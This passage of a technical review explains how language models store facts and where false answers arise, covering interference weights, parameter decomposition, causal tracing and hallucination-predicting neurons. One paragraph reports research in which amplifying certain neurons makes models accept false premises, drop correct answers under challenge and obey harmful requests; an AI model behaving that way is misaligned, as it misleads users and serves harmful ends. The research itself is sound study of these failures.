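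Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute part of the effect to training. In a simplified model with only an embedding and an unembedding, training favoured directions that describe the graph's overall shape. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) studies a different task, learning an order from pairwise comparisons, and argues that a penalty on large weights must favour the orderly arrangement its models learned. Such a penalty can't fully explain the graph results, because the geometry formed in wide models even without it. *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026), an unreviewed replication, reached about 60% accuracy on paths. But its frozen model learned only 0.5% of the connections, so the replication does not show whether a lookup table could have stored them.

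The two teams use "geometric" in somewhat different senses. Noroozizadeh and colleagues emphasize that the arrangement of vectors contains relationships that were not in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues use random facts, which have no such relationships, and the geometry consists of each subject's own answers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider associative memory sufficient for separate facts, but the experiments with random facts suggest that training can write even those into the subject vectors.

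### Attributes in pretrained models

To look for the same structure in pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues compiled attributes of 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They used Anthropic's Claude to generate the data and told it to skip any entity it was unsure about. They then studied five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the unembedding vector of the answer's first token from the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. They used 80% of the subjects for training and the rest for testing.

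The main score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always ranks first in the vocabulary and 0.5 if it always ranks second. At the best layer, the average over the five models was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. The token vectors already contained some of this information, scoring 0.44 for people, but scores rose through the middle layers and then levelled off. Because of this levelling off, the position of the best layer means little. It was the last layer in 11 of the 25 combinations of model and category.

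The researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts in the Wikidata database. They used three of the models and only facts where the answer's first token was among the model's top three predictions. The probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer, so the effect is not an artefact of the data that Claude compiled.

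These results are weaker evidence than the readouts for random facts. A surname may hint at a person's country or language, so a probe could learn such associations without finding a stored fact, and still do better than always guessing the most common answer. On T-REx, the probes were right about 85% of the time for spoken languages but only 30% to 40% for places of birth, which are harder to guess. Ravfogel and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational. They did not swap attributes or replace facts in these models, so it is unknown whether the models use the directions the probes found.

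Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences generated from the same facts, and it recalled 99.4% of them. Probes on the token vectors ranked the right answer first for 71% of unseen subjects, but probes on the vectors after the transformer block did so for only 52%. The researchers suggest that this is because training at the subject's position trains the model to predict the next word of the sentence, which is usually not the answer. When each entity had a single token, the probes succeeded more than 97% of the time. Token vectors can therefore store facts linearly in a model trained on natural language, at least when the model is small and its vocabulary is limited.

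### How a deep model could do both

A pretrained model can't rely on its embedding table alone for facts about people. Most people's names consist of several tokens, and many people share each token, so no single row of the table can contain one person's attributes. The model has to combine the tokens before it can retrieve those attributes.

Multi-step questions cause another problem. If a question asks for the capital of the country where Anna was born, her vector might contain "France", but the capital would be in the vector for "France", and "France" is not in the prompt. Anna's vector could hold the answer to every two-step question, but with 16 relations it would then need 256 codes instead of 16. An MLP could instead store the facts in its weights. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction for this, the MLP's width grows with the number of facts.

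Writing down the intermediate answer avoids the problem, because the model can then use the vector for "France". Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 2,048 subjects on one-layer transformers with 256 dimensions. The models were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations when they wrote down each intermediate answer, but when they had to answer directly, accuracy fell sharply as steps and relations were added.

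A deep model could combine the two forms of storage. An early MLP layer would work as an associative memory, but the value for each complete name would contain all of the person's attributes. Later attention or MLP layers would then select the requested attribute. The probe results fit this, since attributes became easier to read after the first layers, but they would also fit other ways of dividing the work between layers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise expect that geometric vectors could form in any layer, and say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of memory in a deep network.

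With this arrangement, interference could occur at both stages. Suppose the keys for Anna and Ben are similar enough for the early layer to return Anna's attributes plus a fraction r of Ben's. Suppose also that the later layer passes on the place of death in full but lets through a fraction g of the place of birth. Anna was born in Paris and died in London, while for Ben it was the other way round. If the city vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, "London" gets a score of 1 + rg for the question of where Anna died, and "Paris" gets r + g. The margin is

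(1 + rg) − (r + g) = (1 − r)(1 − g)

With r = 0.6 and a perfect selector, the margin is 0.4. If the selector also lets through half of the place of birth, the margin falls to 0.2. The answer "Paris" could then come from either stage, because Paris is both where Ben died and where Anna was born. If Ben had died in Madrid instead, the two causes would produce different answers, with "Madrid" pointing to overlapping keys and "Paris" to a gating failure.

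The early MLP layer would still need as much storage as a lookup table, because it has to hold about log₂ N bits for each of the NR facts. The capacity limits and cross-talk calculations for associative memories would therefore still apply to that layer, but not to later MLP layers that only select attributes, even if changing those later layers' weights also changed the model's factual answers.

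## Can interference between weights be measured in a trained transformer?

The cross-talk calculations so far require a list of the facts a layer stores and the vectors that represent them. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model. To measure overlap in one, researchers try to separate the connections between its parts that improve its predictions from those that exist only because many vectors share a small space.

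### Interference in a toy network

Olah and colleagues at Anthropic first tried this on the toy network that copies each feature to itself. They gave it 100 features and 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. The network is a convenient test because the right virtual weights are known in advance.

The researchers discuss two ways to define an interference weight. The first treats interference as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly the value it would reach if training could set every virtual weight separately. Under the second, a weight is an interference weight if removing it does not raise the loss.

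In the triangle from the first section, the weight of −1/2 from feature 1 to feature 2 counts as interference by either definition. Its ideal value is 0, and removing it would correct the output for feature 2 when only those two features are active and never make that output worse. Now suppose the weight from a feature to itself is 0.8 instead of 1. The missing 0.2 is interference if we compare the weight with its ideal value, but the weight isn't interference if we judge it by the loss, because removing it would erase the feature from the output.

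In the toy network, a weight's effect on the loss was a good guide to whether it belonged to the copying circuit. Comparing the network with a second one trained from a different random start gave a further check. The weights from features to themselves were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

A weight's size was a less reliable guide to whether it was real or interference. Olah and colleagues also trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to reproduce a random pattern of connections between features. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, and they had seen signs of the same overlap in a language model. They call all of these results very preliminary.

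### Writing out every connection

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson used the loss-based definition to look for interference weights in a trained transformer, the one from the first section that completes "ACETYLCHOLIN". It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

The simplest connections lead from the current token straight to the next-token logits. Because the model has no normalisation, the virtual weight from one token to another is the dot product of the first token's embedding and the second token's unembedding vector. There are about 16.8 million of these weights, but the embedding and unembedding matrices together contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set each weight separately.

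The MLP layer needs an extra step because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a sparse substitute for the MLP layer that receives the same input and learns to predict the MLP's output. The transcoder has 4,096 features instead of the MLP's 1,024 neurons, and a penalty during training keeps most of them inactive on any given token. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern. The prediction is imperfect, so the researchers add the error back at each token. This keeps the expanded model's output the same as the original's, but they don't measure any interference within the error.

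Attention adds the most connections, since each of the four heads can carry information from any token to any logit or feature. The model's 1,024 positions also count as inputs, which gives 5,120 inputs in all and six groups of virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Input to logit, through attention | 83.9 |
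| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Input to input, to determine where attention goes | 104.9 |

Together, these are the 331 million virtual weights mentioned in the first section.

Turner and colleagues then use two measures to describe what a weight does. Its *effectiveness* estimates how much removing it would change the next-token distribution. They calculate this with the variance approximation to the KL divergence, averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text. Its *helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when they remove that weight alone, which is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it makes them worse.

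For weights that lead straight to a logit, helpfulness is easy to calculate. Suppose a weight adds c to a token's logit, and the model gives that token a probability of p. If a different token comes next in the text, removing the weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − exp(−c)))

which is negative when c is positive. If the token does come next, the change is the same amount plus c.

With c = 2 and p = 0.001, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.0009 when the token is wrong and raises it by 2.0 when the token is right. The weight would help overall even if the token were right only once in 2,000 times. It therefore takes a lot of text to tell whether such a weight helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues used about a billion tokens and measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

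### A large weight that is always wrong

The last token of "ACETYLCHOLIN" is "IN". Of all the weights that lead directly from "IN" to another token's logit, the largest raises "utions". (The direct path as a whole raises "Mrs" most, because it also includes the token's position.) In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight increases the loss whenever it has any effect. If training could have set the weight separately, there would have been no reason to make it large, which is good evidence that it is a by-product of the shared dimensions.

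It does very little damage, however, because other paths lower the logit for "utions" so far that raising it again barely changes the token's probability. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top two led to "T" and to "E", which correctly completes the word. The others near the top also led to plausible upper-case continuations.

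A strong push towards a wrong token isn't always interference, because a weight can contribute to an error on one prompt and still be helpful on average across all the text where it has an effect. For example, the MLP layer's push towards "ATION" would produce the non-word "ACETYLCHOLINATION", but the weights responsible may well be helpful on average because "ATION" is a common ending in upper-case titles.

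Transcoder features show the same variety. One responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights make an East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters more likely, which are sensible predictions there. Another responds mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights connect to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but some of the most harmful weights still ranked among the helpful ones.

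Large weights can also look important when their effects cancel out. For a feature that responds to line breaks in code, the largest positive inputs come from the token's position. Position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite direction, so the two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount.

### How common and how strong are harmful weights?

Turner and colleagues compared helpful and harmful weights across the whole model by sampling 1,111 weights from the full range of effectiveness. The least effective ones had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but all the sampled weights at the top were helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. One would expect this from training, since correcting the weights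 that affect the loss most reduces it most.

The researchers also removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. The typical probability of the correct token falls by about 1% when loss rises by 0.011 nats, and by about 7% when it rises by 0.070 nats. Removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, did serious damage.

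In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% were dead, meaning they had no effect. The remaining 40% or so were harmful on average, though some of these averages are too close to zero for the sign to be certain.

Harmful weights are therefore almost as common as helpful ones, but much weaker. In the random sample, the helpful effects summed to about 13 times the harmful ones. Scaling both sums to all 331 million weights gives roughly 6 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm per token. This estimate is very rough, because the effects of removing single weights don't simply add up, and about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the help. Still, 0.5 nats of harm would be noticeable in a model whose loss is 3.38.

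These numbers also depend on which units each weight connects. Some of the transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated patterns, and Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would leave fewer helpful weights to examine. The result for "IN" and "utions" doesn't have this problem, since both are tokens.

### Could interference weights still cause factual errors?

The measurements count against the idea that harmful weights dominate a model's ordinary predictions. The removal experiment tests whether the small contributions of many weights add up to a large effect. Removing the least effective 70% of weights, about 232 million, raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, so as a group they were slightly helpful.

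But an average over training text can hide a weight's effect on rare facts. Suppose a rare question has two plausible answers, and without one harmful weight the right answer's logit would be 0.3 higher than the wrong one's. If the weight adds 0.5 to the wrong answer's logit, the wrong answer becomes more likely. If the question appears ten times in the 537 million tokens and the weight has no effect anywhere else, its effectiveness is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The cutoff for removing the least effective 85% was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so this weight would be removed even though it causes the error on its own.

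Ten weaker weights that each add 0.05 could together cause the same error. Removing any one of them would leave the wrong answer in first place, so testing one weight at a time would not reveal their combined effect.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note that a complete account of n components would require testing every combination, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. They instead train a ranking of the components. At each training step, they choose at random how many of the top-ranked components to leave intact, alter the rest, and adjust the ranking to preserve a chosen behaviour. They applied the method to models as large as Llama 3.1 8B. Since the user chooses the behaviour, one could train the ranking on questions a model gets wrong instead of ordinary text.

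The tiny transformer is not well suited to testing factual recall. It was trained on each sequence only once, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so it had little chance to learn rare facts. The "ACETYLCHOLINE" example concerns the spelling of a word, not a fact about the world.

The evidence is weaker for larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights connecting features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected that these weights were interference but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues say that effectiveness and helpfulness do not scale well to the largest models, except for weights that connect directly to the logits.

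### Decomposing the parameters instead

A virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so removing a virtual weight does not correspond to any simple change in the original parameters. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting up the parameters themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that looks for components that add up to the original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to process each input.

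This first method was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* made the approach more practical by splitting each matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output, much like a single neuron. To find which pieces matter for a given input, the method weakens the others by random amounts and checks whether the model's output changes.

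*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. The average token needed only 205. Keeping only those pieces for each token raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the original model's loss after 12% of its training, so the decomposition captures much of what the model does but leaves out a substantial part.

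The pieces that a token doesn't seem to need can still matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to weaken them. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They explain that an optimiser can exploit random interference in unused parts of a network, much as the ten weak weights above could combine to change an answer. However, they suspect that a better decomposition would be much more robust, so it is unclear how much of the damage interference caused. The combinations that such a search finds may also be extremely rare in practice.

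Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found that this method worked poorly on larger models. They decomposed one matrix from each of three models, and asked a language model to pick the odd one out among five examples, four of which activated the same piece. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They compared the method with a transcoder, which they show is a special case of parameter decomposition, and with a new method that ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations:

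| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a feature can be easy to describe without the network using it, so this test alone is not strong evidence. Cao and colleagues therefore also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in all the others. In Qwen, this ratio was 6.7 times as high as for random pieces. With Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it was no higher than for random pieces.

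Turner and colleagues expect interference to appear even with better pieces, because pieces in different layers still connect through the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues examined how their model closes brackets and chooses pronouns, and Cao and colleagues traced how GPT-2 keeps track of names in a sentence, so neither study links interference to a factual error.

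## Where do pretrained language models lose the correct answer?

Turner and colleagues started from a model's connections and measured what each one did. To study a factual error, researchers can also start from the wrong answer and work backwards to the layers where it became more likely than the correct one. This doesn't require a list of the facts the model stores, so it is possible in pretrained models with billions of parameters. However, errors with different causes can look alike.

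### How a fact reaches the last position

When a model completes "The capital of France is", recall seems to happen in stages. MLP layers add attributes of France to the residual stream at the position of "France". Attention carries some of those attributes to the position of "is", where later layers raise the logit of "Paris" above those of other tokens.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's embedding so that the model lost the right answer, then restored parts of the activations from a run without noise. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers was especially effective at recovering the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions to see when the last position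 depended on information from the others. They concluded that MLP layers enrich the subject's vector with attributes before attention extracts the one needed to answer the question.

Experiments on newer models also point to the middle MLP layers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took trivia questions that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could answer, and set the MLP outputs of seven consecutive layers to zero. The right answers lost the most probability when the zeroed layers were 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, or 20 to 26 in Mistral. When they compared components, removing the MLP outputs made a typical right answer about 15,000 times less likely, and removing the attention outputs made it about 50 times less likely. Removing both did slightly less damage than removing the MLP outputs alone, so the effects are not additive. These numbers are only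 a rough guide to where recall happens, because the search skipped the first eight layers and zeroing seven layers at once gives the later ones very unusual inputs.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that several distinct mechanisms contribute to recall for a small set of facts. Each mechanism was insufficient alone, but their sum was much more reliable. They call this the additive motif.

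Additive recall makes it harder to tell where an error comes from. Suppose three mechanisms add 2, 2 and 1 to the logit of "Paris", and 0, 2 and 0 to that of "London". "Paris" leads by 3. If interference adds 1.2 to "London" in each mechanism, "London" leads by 0.6. Repairing any one of the three would restore the right answer, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the error had only one cause.

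### Missing attributes and failed selection

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted errors by stage of recall in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They gave Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B about 80,000 queries from ParaRel, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank facts, each with one correct answer. They counted an answer as wrong if the most likely capitalised token was not the start of the correct answer.

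For each error, the researchers projected the MLP outputs at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary. If the right answer was among the top 1% of tokens in at least one layer, they assumed the model had retrieved it but failed to select it, and called this an extraction error. If the right answer never reached the top 1%, they called it an enrichment error, meaning that the MLP layers had not supplied enough knowledge about the subject.

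| | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Number of errors | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment errors | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Extraction errors | 78% | 70% | 33% |

The top 1% is a generous threshold. In Llama 2 it includes 320 tokens, and the answer only has to be among them in one of the 32 layers. If its rank were random and independent in every layer, it would have a more than 25% chance of reaching the top 1% in at least one. Vocabulary projections are also unreliable in early layers, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

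This rule also cannot identify interference. The idealised layer from the earlier error-rate calculation has no selection step and stores every fact it is asked about. With 20,000 facts, cross-talk alone makes it answer 65% of queries wrongly. In about 85% of those errors, the right answer would still rank in the top 1%, so the rule would mislabel them as failed selection. It would mislabel the other 15% as missing knowledge.

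Yu and colleagues also tested enrichment and extraction errors with an adapted form of causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's embedding and kept the cases where this moved the model towards the right answer. They then swapped individual MLP and attention outputs between the original and noisy runs. The outputs with the largest effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject for enrichment errors, and from upper attention layers at the last position for extraction errors.

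This is good evidence that the two groups of errors differ inside the model, but weaker evidence about what caused them. An attention output contains whatever the MLP layers wrote at the positions it reads, so swapping that output can repair an error that started in an MLP layer.

In extraction errors, the subject's embedding had an average dot product of 1.69 with the wrong answer and 1.17 with the right one, compared with 0.81 and 0.47 in enrichment errors. For extraction errors, 55% of the noise samples made the model prefer the right answer, compared with 14% for enrichment errors. These results suggest that in many extraction errors the two answers score closely, and a strong association favours the wrong one. The paper describes the models as less certain when making enrichment errors, but its table shows slightly higher entropy for extraction errors (4.76 against 4.54), so uncertainty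 doesn't clearly separate the two.

Yu and colleagues tested whether repairing both stages would help by fine-tuning the models with an extra loss. This loss rewarded MLP outputs that favoured the right answer and attention outputs that favoured it over the wrong one. On reworded versions of the training questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, Llama 2 then answered 47.6% correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of its existing correct answers, compared with 82.3%. Because the loss repaired both stages for every question, the result doesn't show that each type of error needs a different repair.

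More recent evidence supports the division between storage and selection, but not necessarily the percentages. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B the five-digit codes of 1,600 invented entities. They did this by training LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the frozen weight matrices, in different parts of the model. When the questions had varied wording, the model learned all the codes with adapters in the MLP layers, but got only 12% right with adapters in the matrices that determine where attention goes. The MLP adapters had an advantage because they covered more and larger matrices, but the difference fits the idea that MLP layers store facts more easily than attention does.

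The gating failures in the small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained also resemble extraction errors. But Yu and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers in their data were other attributes of the same subject.

### Answering instead of declining

When a model lacks a fact and outputs a false answer, something must have made that answer more likely than "I don't know."

One possible source of the error is the model's signal that it recognises the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that correspond to whether a model knows an entity. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that the mechanisms they identified in base models also changed the behaviour of chat models. In case studies from the same year, researchers at Anthropic linked specific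 features to false answers.

Such a signal could fail even without overlap between facts. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a logit of 5 and the best guess has a logit of 3. If recognising the name lowers the refusal's logit by 3, the guess's logit is then higher by 1. This is useful when the model knows the answer, but a model that recognises a person's name without knowing where they were born will name a birthplace when it should have refused.

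Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict false answers. They asked models questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and sampled ten responses to each. From these they kept 1,000 questions with ten correct responses and 1,000 with ten false ones, leaving out refusals. For every neuron j they then measured its contribution at the answer's tokens,

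‖h_j w_j‖ / ‖Σ_i h_i w_i‖

where h is a neuron's activation and w its output vector. A classifier with a strong penalty on the number of neurons it could use then learned to tell false answers from correct ones.

In six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier selected only 0.001% to 0.035% of the neurons. On TriviaQA test sets with equal numbers of correct and false answers, it classified 70% to 84% of the answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% when it used the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions and usually worked on questions about things that do not exist, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was right on only 43% of the latter.

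This measure uses only the length of a neuron's output, so a neuron that promotes "Paris" and one that promotes "London" equally strongly would get the same value. It can indicate that a model is likely to be wrong, but not which stored fact, if any, interfered.

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text in the prompt, give up correct answers when challenged, and obey harmful requests. For example, one model answered a question about cats' feathers as if cats had them. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when the response is false or unsafe. The trend was not always steady, and very large factors may push activations outside their normal range.

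The classifiers also worked on the base models, before training to follow instructions, so these neurons seem to form during pretraining. If Gao and colleagues are right about what the neurons do, the neurons reflect a tendency to answer when the model should decline. That tendency is a different problem from overlapping facts or a failure to select among attributes.

Cavus and colleagues repeated part of this research on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random false answer higher than a random correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Classifiers using four to nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons scored 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on Google searches.

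The selected neurons were much less stable. Across the three datasets, 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had not selected. When the researchers resampled the training data, the selected sets overlapped by only 45% to 69%. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many similar neurons, of which the classifier picks a few. Cavus and colleagues point out that features in superposition would be expected to show this pattern, but the finding concerns how the model represents a warning sign, not how it stores facts.

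Suppressing the neurons slightly lowered the models' accuracy. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons from the same layers were suppressed. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues treat these changes as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but the changes are very small. Refusals also counted as wrong answers, so suppression could have lowered accuracy by making the models refuse more often, without producing more false statements.

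### MLP layers can promote false answers

A false answer might come from an absence of knowledge, with MLP layers contributing little and general language patterns filling the gap. Ryu and colleagues tested how much the middle MLP layers support each token, true or false. They first found the seven-layer span that mattered most for correct answers, then computed

δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_removed(v)

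where p_removed is the distribution when the MLP outputs in that span are zero. If δ is 3, these layers make token v about 20 times as likely as it would be without them.

In correct answers, names and numbers had high values and function words had values near zero. The researchers also examined false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In all three models, tokens in the false part of an answer had high values more often than the answer's other tokens.

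When asked which Northern European country had scored best in the PISA school tests since 2015, Llama 3.1 answered "Finland" instead of "Estonia". "Finland" had a high value, so the middle MLP layers apparently made this false answer more likely rather than merely failing to provide the right one.

Part of the difference may reflect the type of token, because the false part of an answer probably contains more names and numbers than the rest, and these have high values even when they are true. A fairer test would compare false names with true names.

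Ryu and colleagues used the signal, δ, to change how the models choose their next token. Their method lowers the score of tokens with δ above 3 and raises the score of those with δ between 0.5 and 3. A small network estimates δ to save time. The main score on TruthfulQA, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, rose from 44.4% to 48.5% for Llama, from 41.6% to 43.4% for Mistral and from 39.7% to 42.2% for Qwen. Llama's gain came entirely from more informative answers, as its truthfulness fell from 62.9% to 62.0%. The estimated signal did better than the exact one in all three models, so the benefit may not depend on measuring the MLP contribution accurately.

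These results are equally compatible with interference, since cross-talk from other facts would also be an MLP contribution to a false token, and with a misconception the model learned from its training text. Ryu and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use knowledge the model has.

### Distance from known facts

Signs of an error may appear in the output probabilities, which researchers often summarise by their entropy, −Σ p_t log p_t. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Liang and colleagues argue that the residual stream contains a better signal, because the unembedding discards most of the information about where a vector lies.

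Suppose only two tokens matter, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If we ignore normalisation, the residual vectors (3, 0) and (3, 100) both give the first token a lead of 6 logits, so the entropy is the same. But if a known fact usually produces (3, 0), the second vector is 100 units away from the usual vector.

The geometric margin measures this distance. For each fact i that a model knows, Liang and colleagues average the final-layer vectors from several wordings of the question to get a centre m_i. The margin of a new question x is the distance from its vector h(x) to the nearest centre:

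δ(x) = min_i ‖h(x) − m_i‖

A small geometric margin is a good sign, unlike a small decoding margin. Liang and colleagues interpret the centres as attractors, states that the model's computation converges towards when it recalls a fact. The measurement only requires that known questions produce vectors close to their centres, whether or not the centres are attractors.

In an experiment with invented entities, the average margin was 22 for entities the model had learned and 133 for entities it had never seen. The model still gave confident codes for some of the unseen entities. The margin separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000), and entropy nearly did (0.981). But an entropy threshold strict enough to catch every false answer would also have rejected 99.5% of the correct ones, because the most confident false answers had almost no entropy. A margin threshold that caught every false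 answer would have rejected no correct ones.

These errors were certainly due to missing knowledge, because the codes were random and the model had never seen the ones for these entities. The margin was much less useful when the prompt contained a code that contradicted the stored one. The nearest centre then belonged to the right entity in 96% of cases, but the model gave the stored code only 32% of the time. A small distance to a known fact therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

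The result also depended on how the model had learned the facts. The MLP adapter scored 0.993 over all test conditions after training on 53 wordings of the question. After training on a single wording, it scored 0.948 for 25 entities but 0.434 for 1,600, which is worse than guessing. Liang and colleagues suggest that the vectors become crowded as facts are added, and that varied wording keeps them apart. However, they state in one part of the paper that the training data included no refusals, but in another they list 1,000 refusals for unknown entities. Those refusals might have helped to separate known from unknown entities.

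### Does the margin work on real facts?

To test whether this also holds for knowledge from pretraining, Liang and colleagues asked the original Qwen2.5-3B 120 questions about capitals, 40 about official languages and 36 about continents. It answered 149 of the 196 correctly. The margin again separated correct from false answers perfectly, while entropy had an AUROC of 0.622.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built centres only for the 149 facts the model got right. Every correct answer therefore had its own centre, and no false answer did, which can produce a perfect score even if the vectors contain no information. Suppose each wording of each question gives a random vector of length 1 in a high-dimensional space. A vector is about 0.82 from a three-wording average that includes it and about 1.15 from one that doesn't. If the tested wording was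 among the three, the margin would separate known facts from the rest even in this random data. The measured distances of 44.7 and 87.5 differ by more than they would for random vectors, so the vectors probably have some real structure, but the test can't measure how much.

The types of question were also very unevenly split. The model got 115 of the 120 questions about capitals right, so 42 of its 47 errors concerned languages or continents, while most of the centres came from capitals. Part of the distance could therefore reflect the type of question.

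A test with centres from capitals alone shows how far the measure carries over to other facts. All scores are AUROCs:

| Centres from | Tested on | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | All three types | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Capitals | Capitals | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| Capitals | Languages | 0.171 | 1.000 |
| Capitals | Continents | 0.528 | 0.512 |

For languages, false answers were usually closer to the centres than correct ones, and entropy separated the two perfectly. Liang and colleagues had more success with a small network trained on questions about capitals to predict the margin. On the two other question types combined, it scored 0.887, compared with 0.670 for entropy. There may therefore be a general sign that the model can answer correctly, but distance to particular facts doesn't seem to be it.

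On TruthfulQA, the margin reached 0.858 and entropy 0.656. The model answered only 59 of the 817 questions correctly, and the centres again came from those 59, so this test has the same problem.

### Whose code does a wrong answer borrow?

The experiment with invented entities is a more direct test for overlap between facts. If an unseen entity's vector resembles a stored key, an associative memory should return that key's code. The wrong codes matched stored ones 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance. But only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the entity whose vector was nearest.

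Liang and colleagues conclude that the adapter had made the model more likely to produce training codes in general, and they reject superposition as the explanation. When they placed adapters throughout the model and increased their rank, which determines their size, from 8 to 64, the share of wrong answers that were stored codes rose from 31% to 80.5%. If a shortage of space had caused these errors, larger adapters should have lowered that share.

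This is evidence against the simplest version of the interference account, but it doesn't rule out cross-talk. The researchers measured distances in the final layer, whereas cross-talk would depend on overlap between the keys that enter each MLP layer. The model also has no stored answer for an unseen entity, so even weak cross-talk could determine which code it outputs. Settling the question would require tracing a borrowed code back to the weights that stored it.

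### Are larger models more confident when they are wrong?

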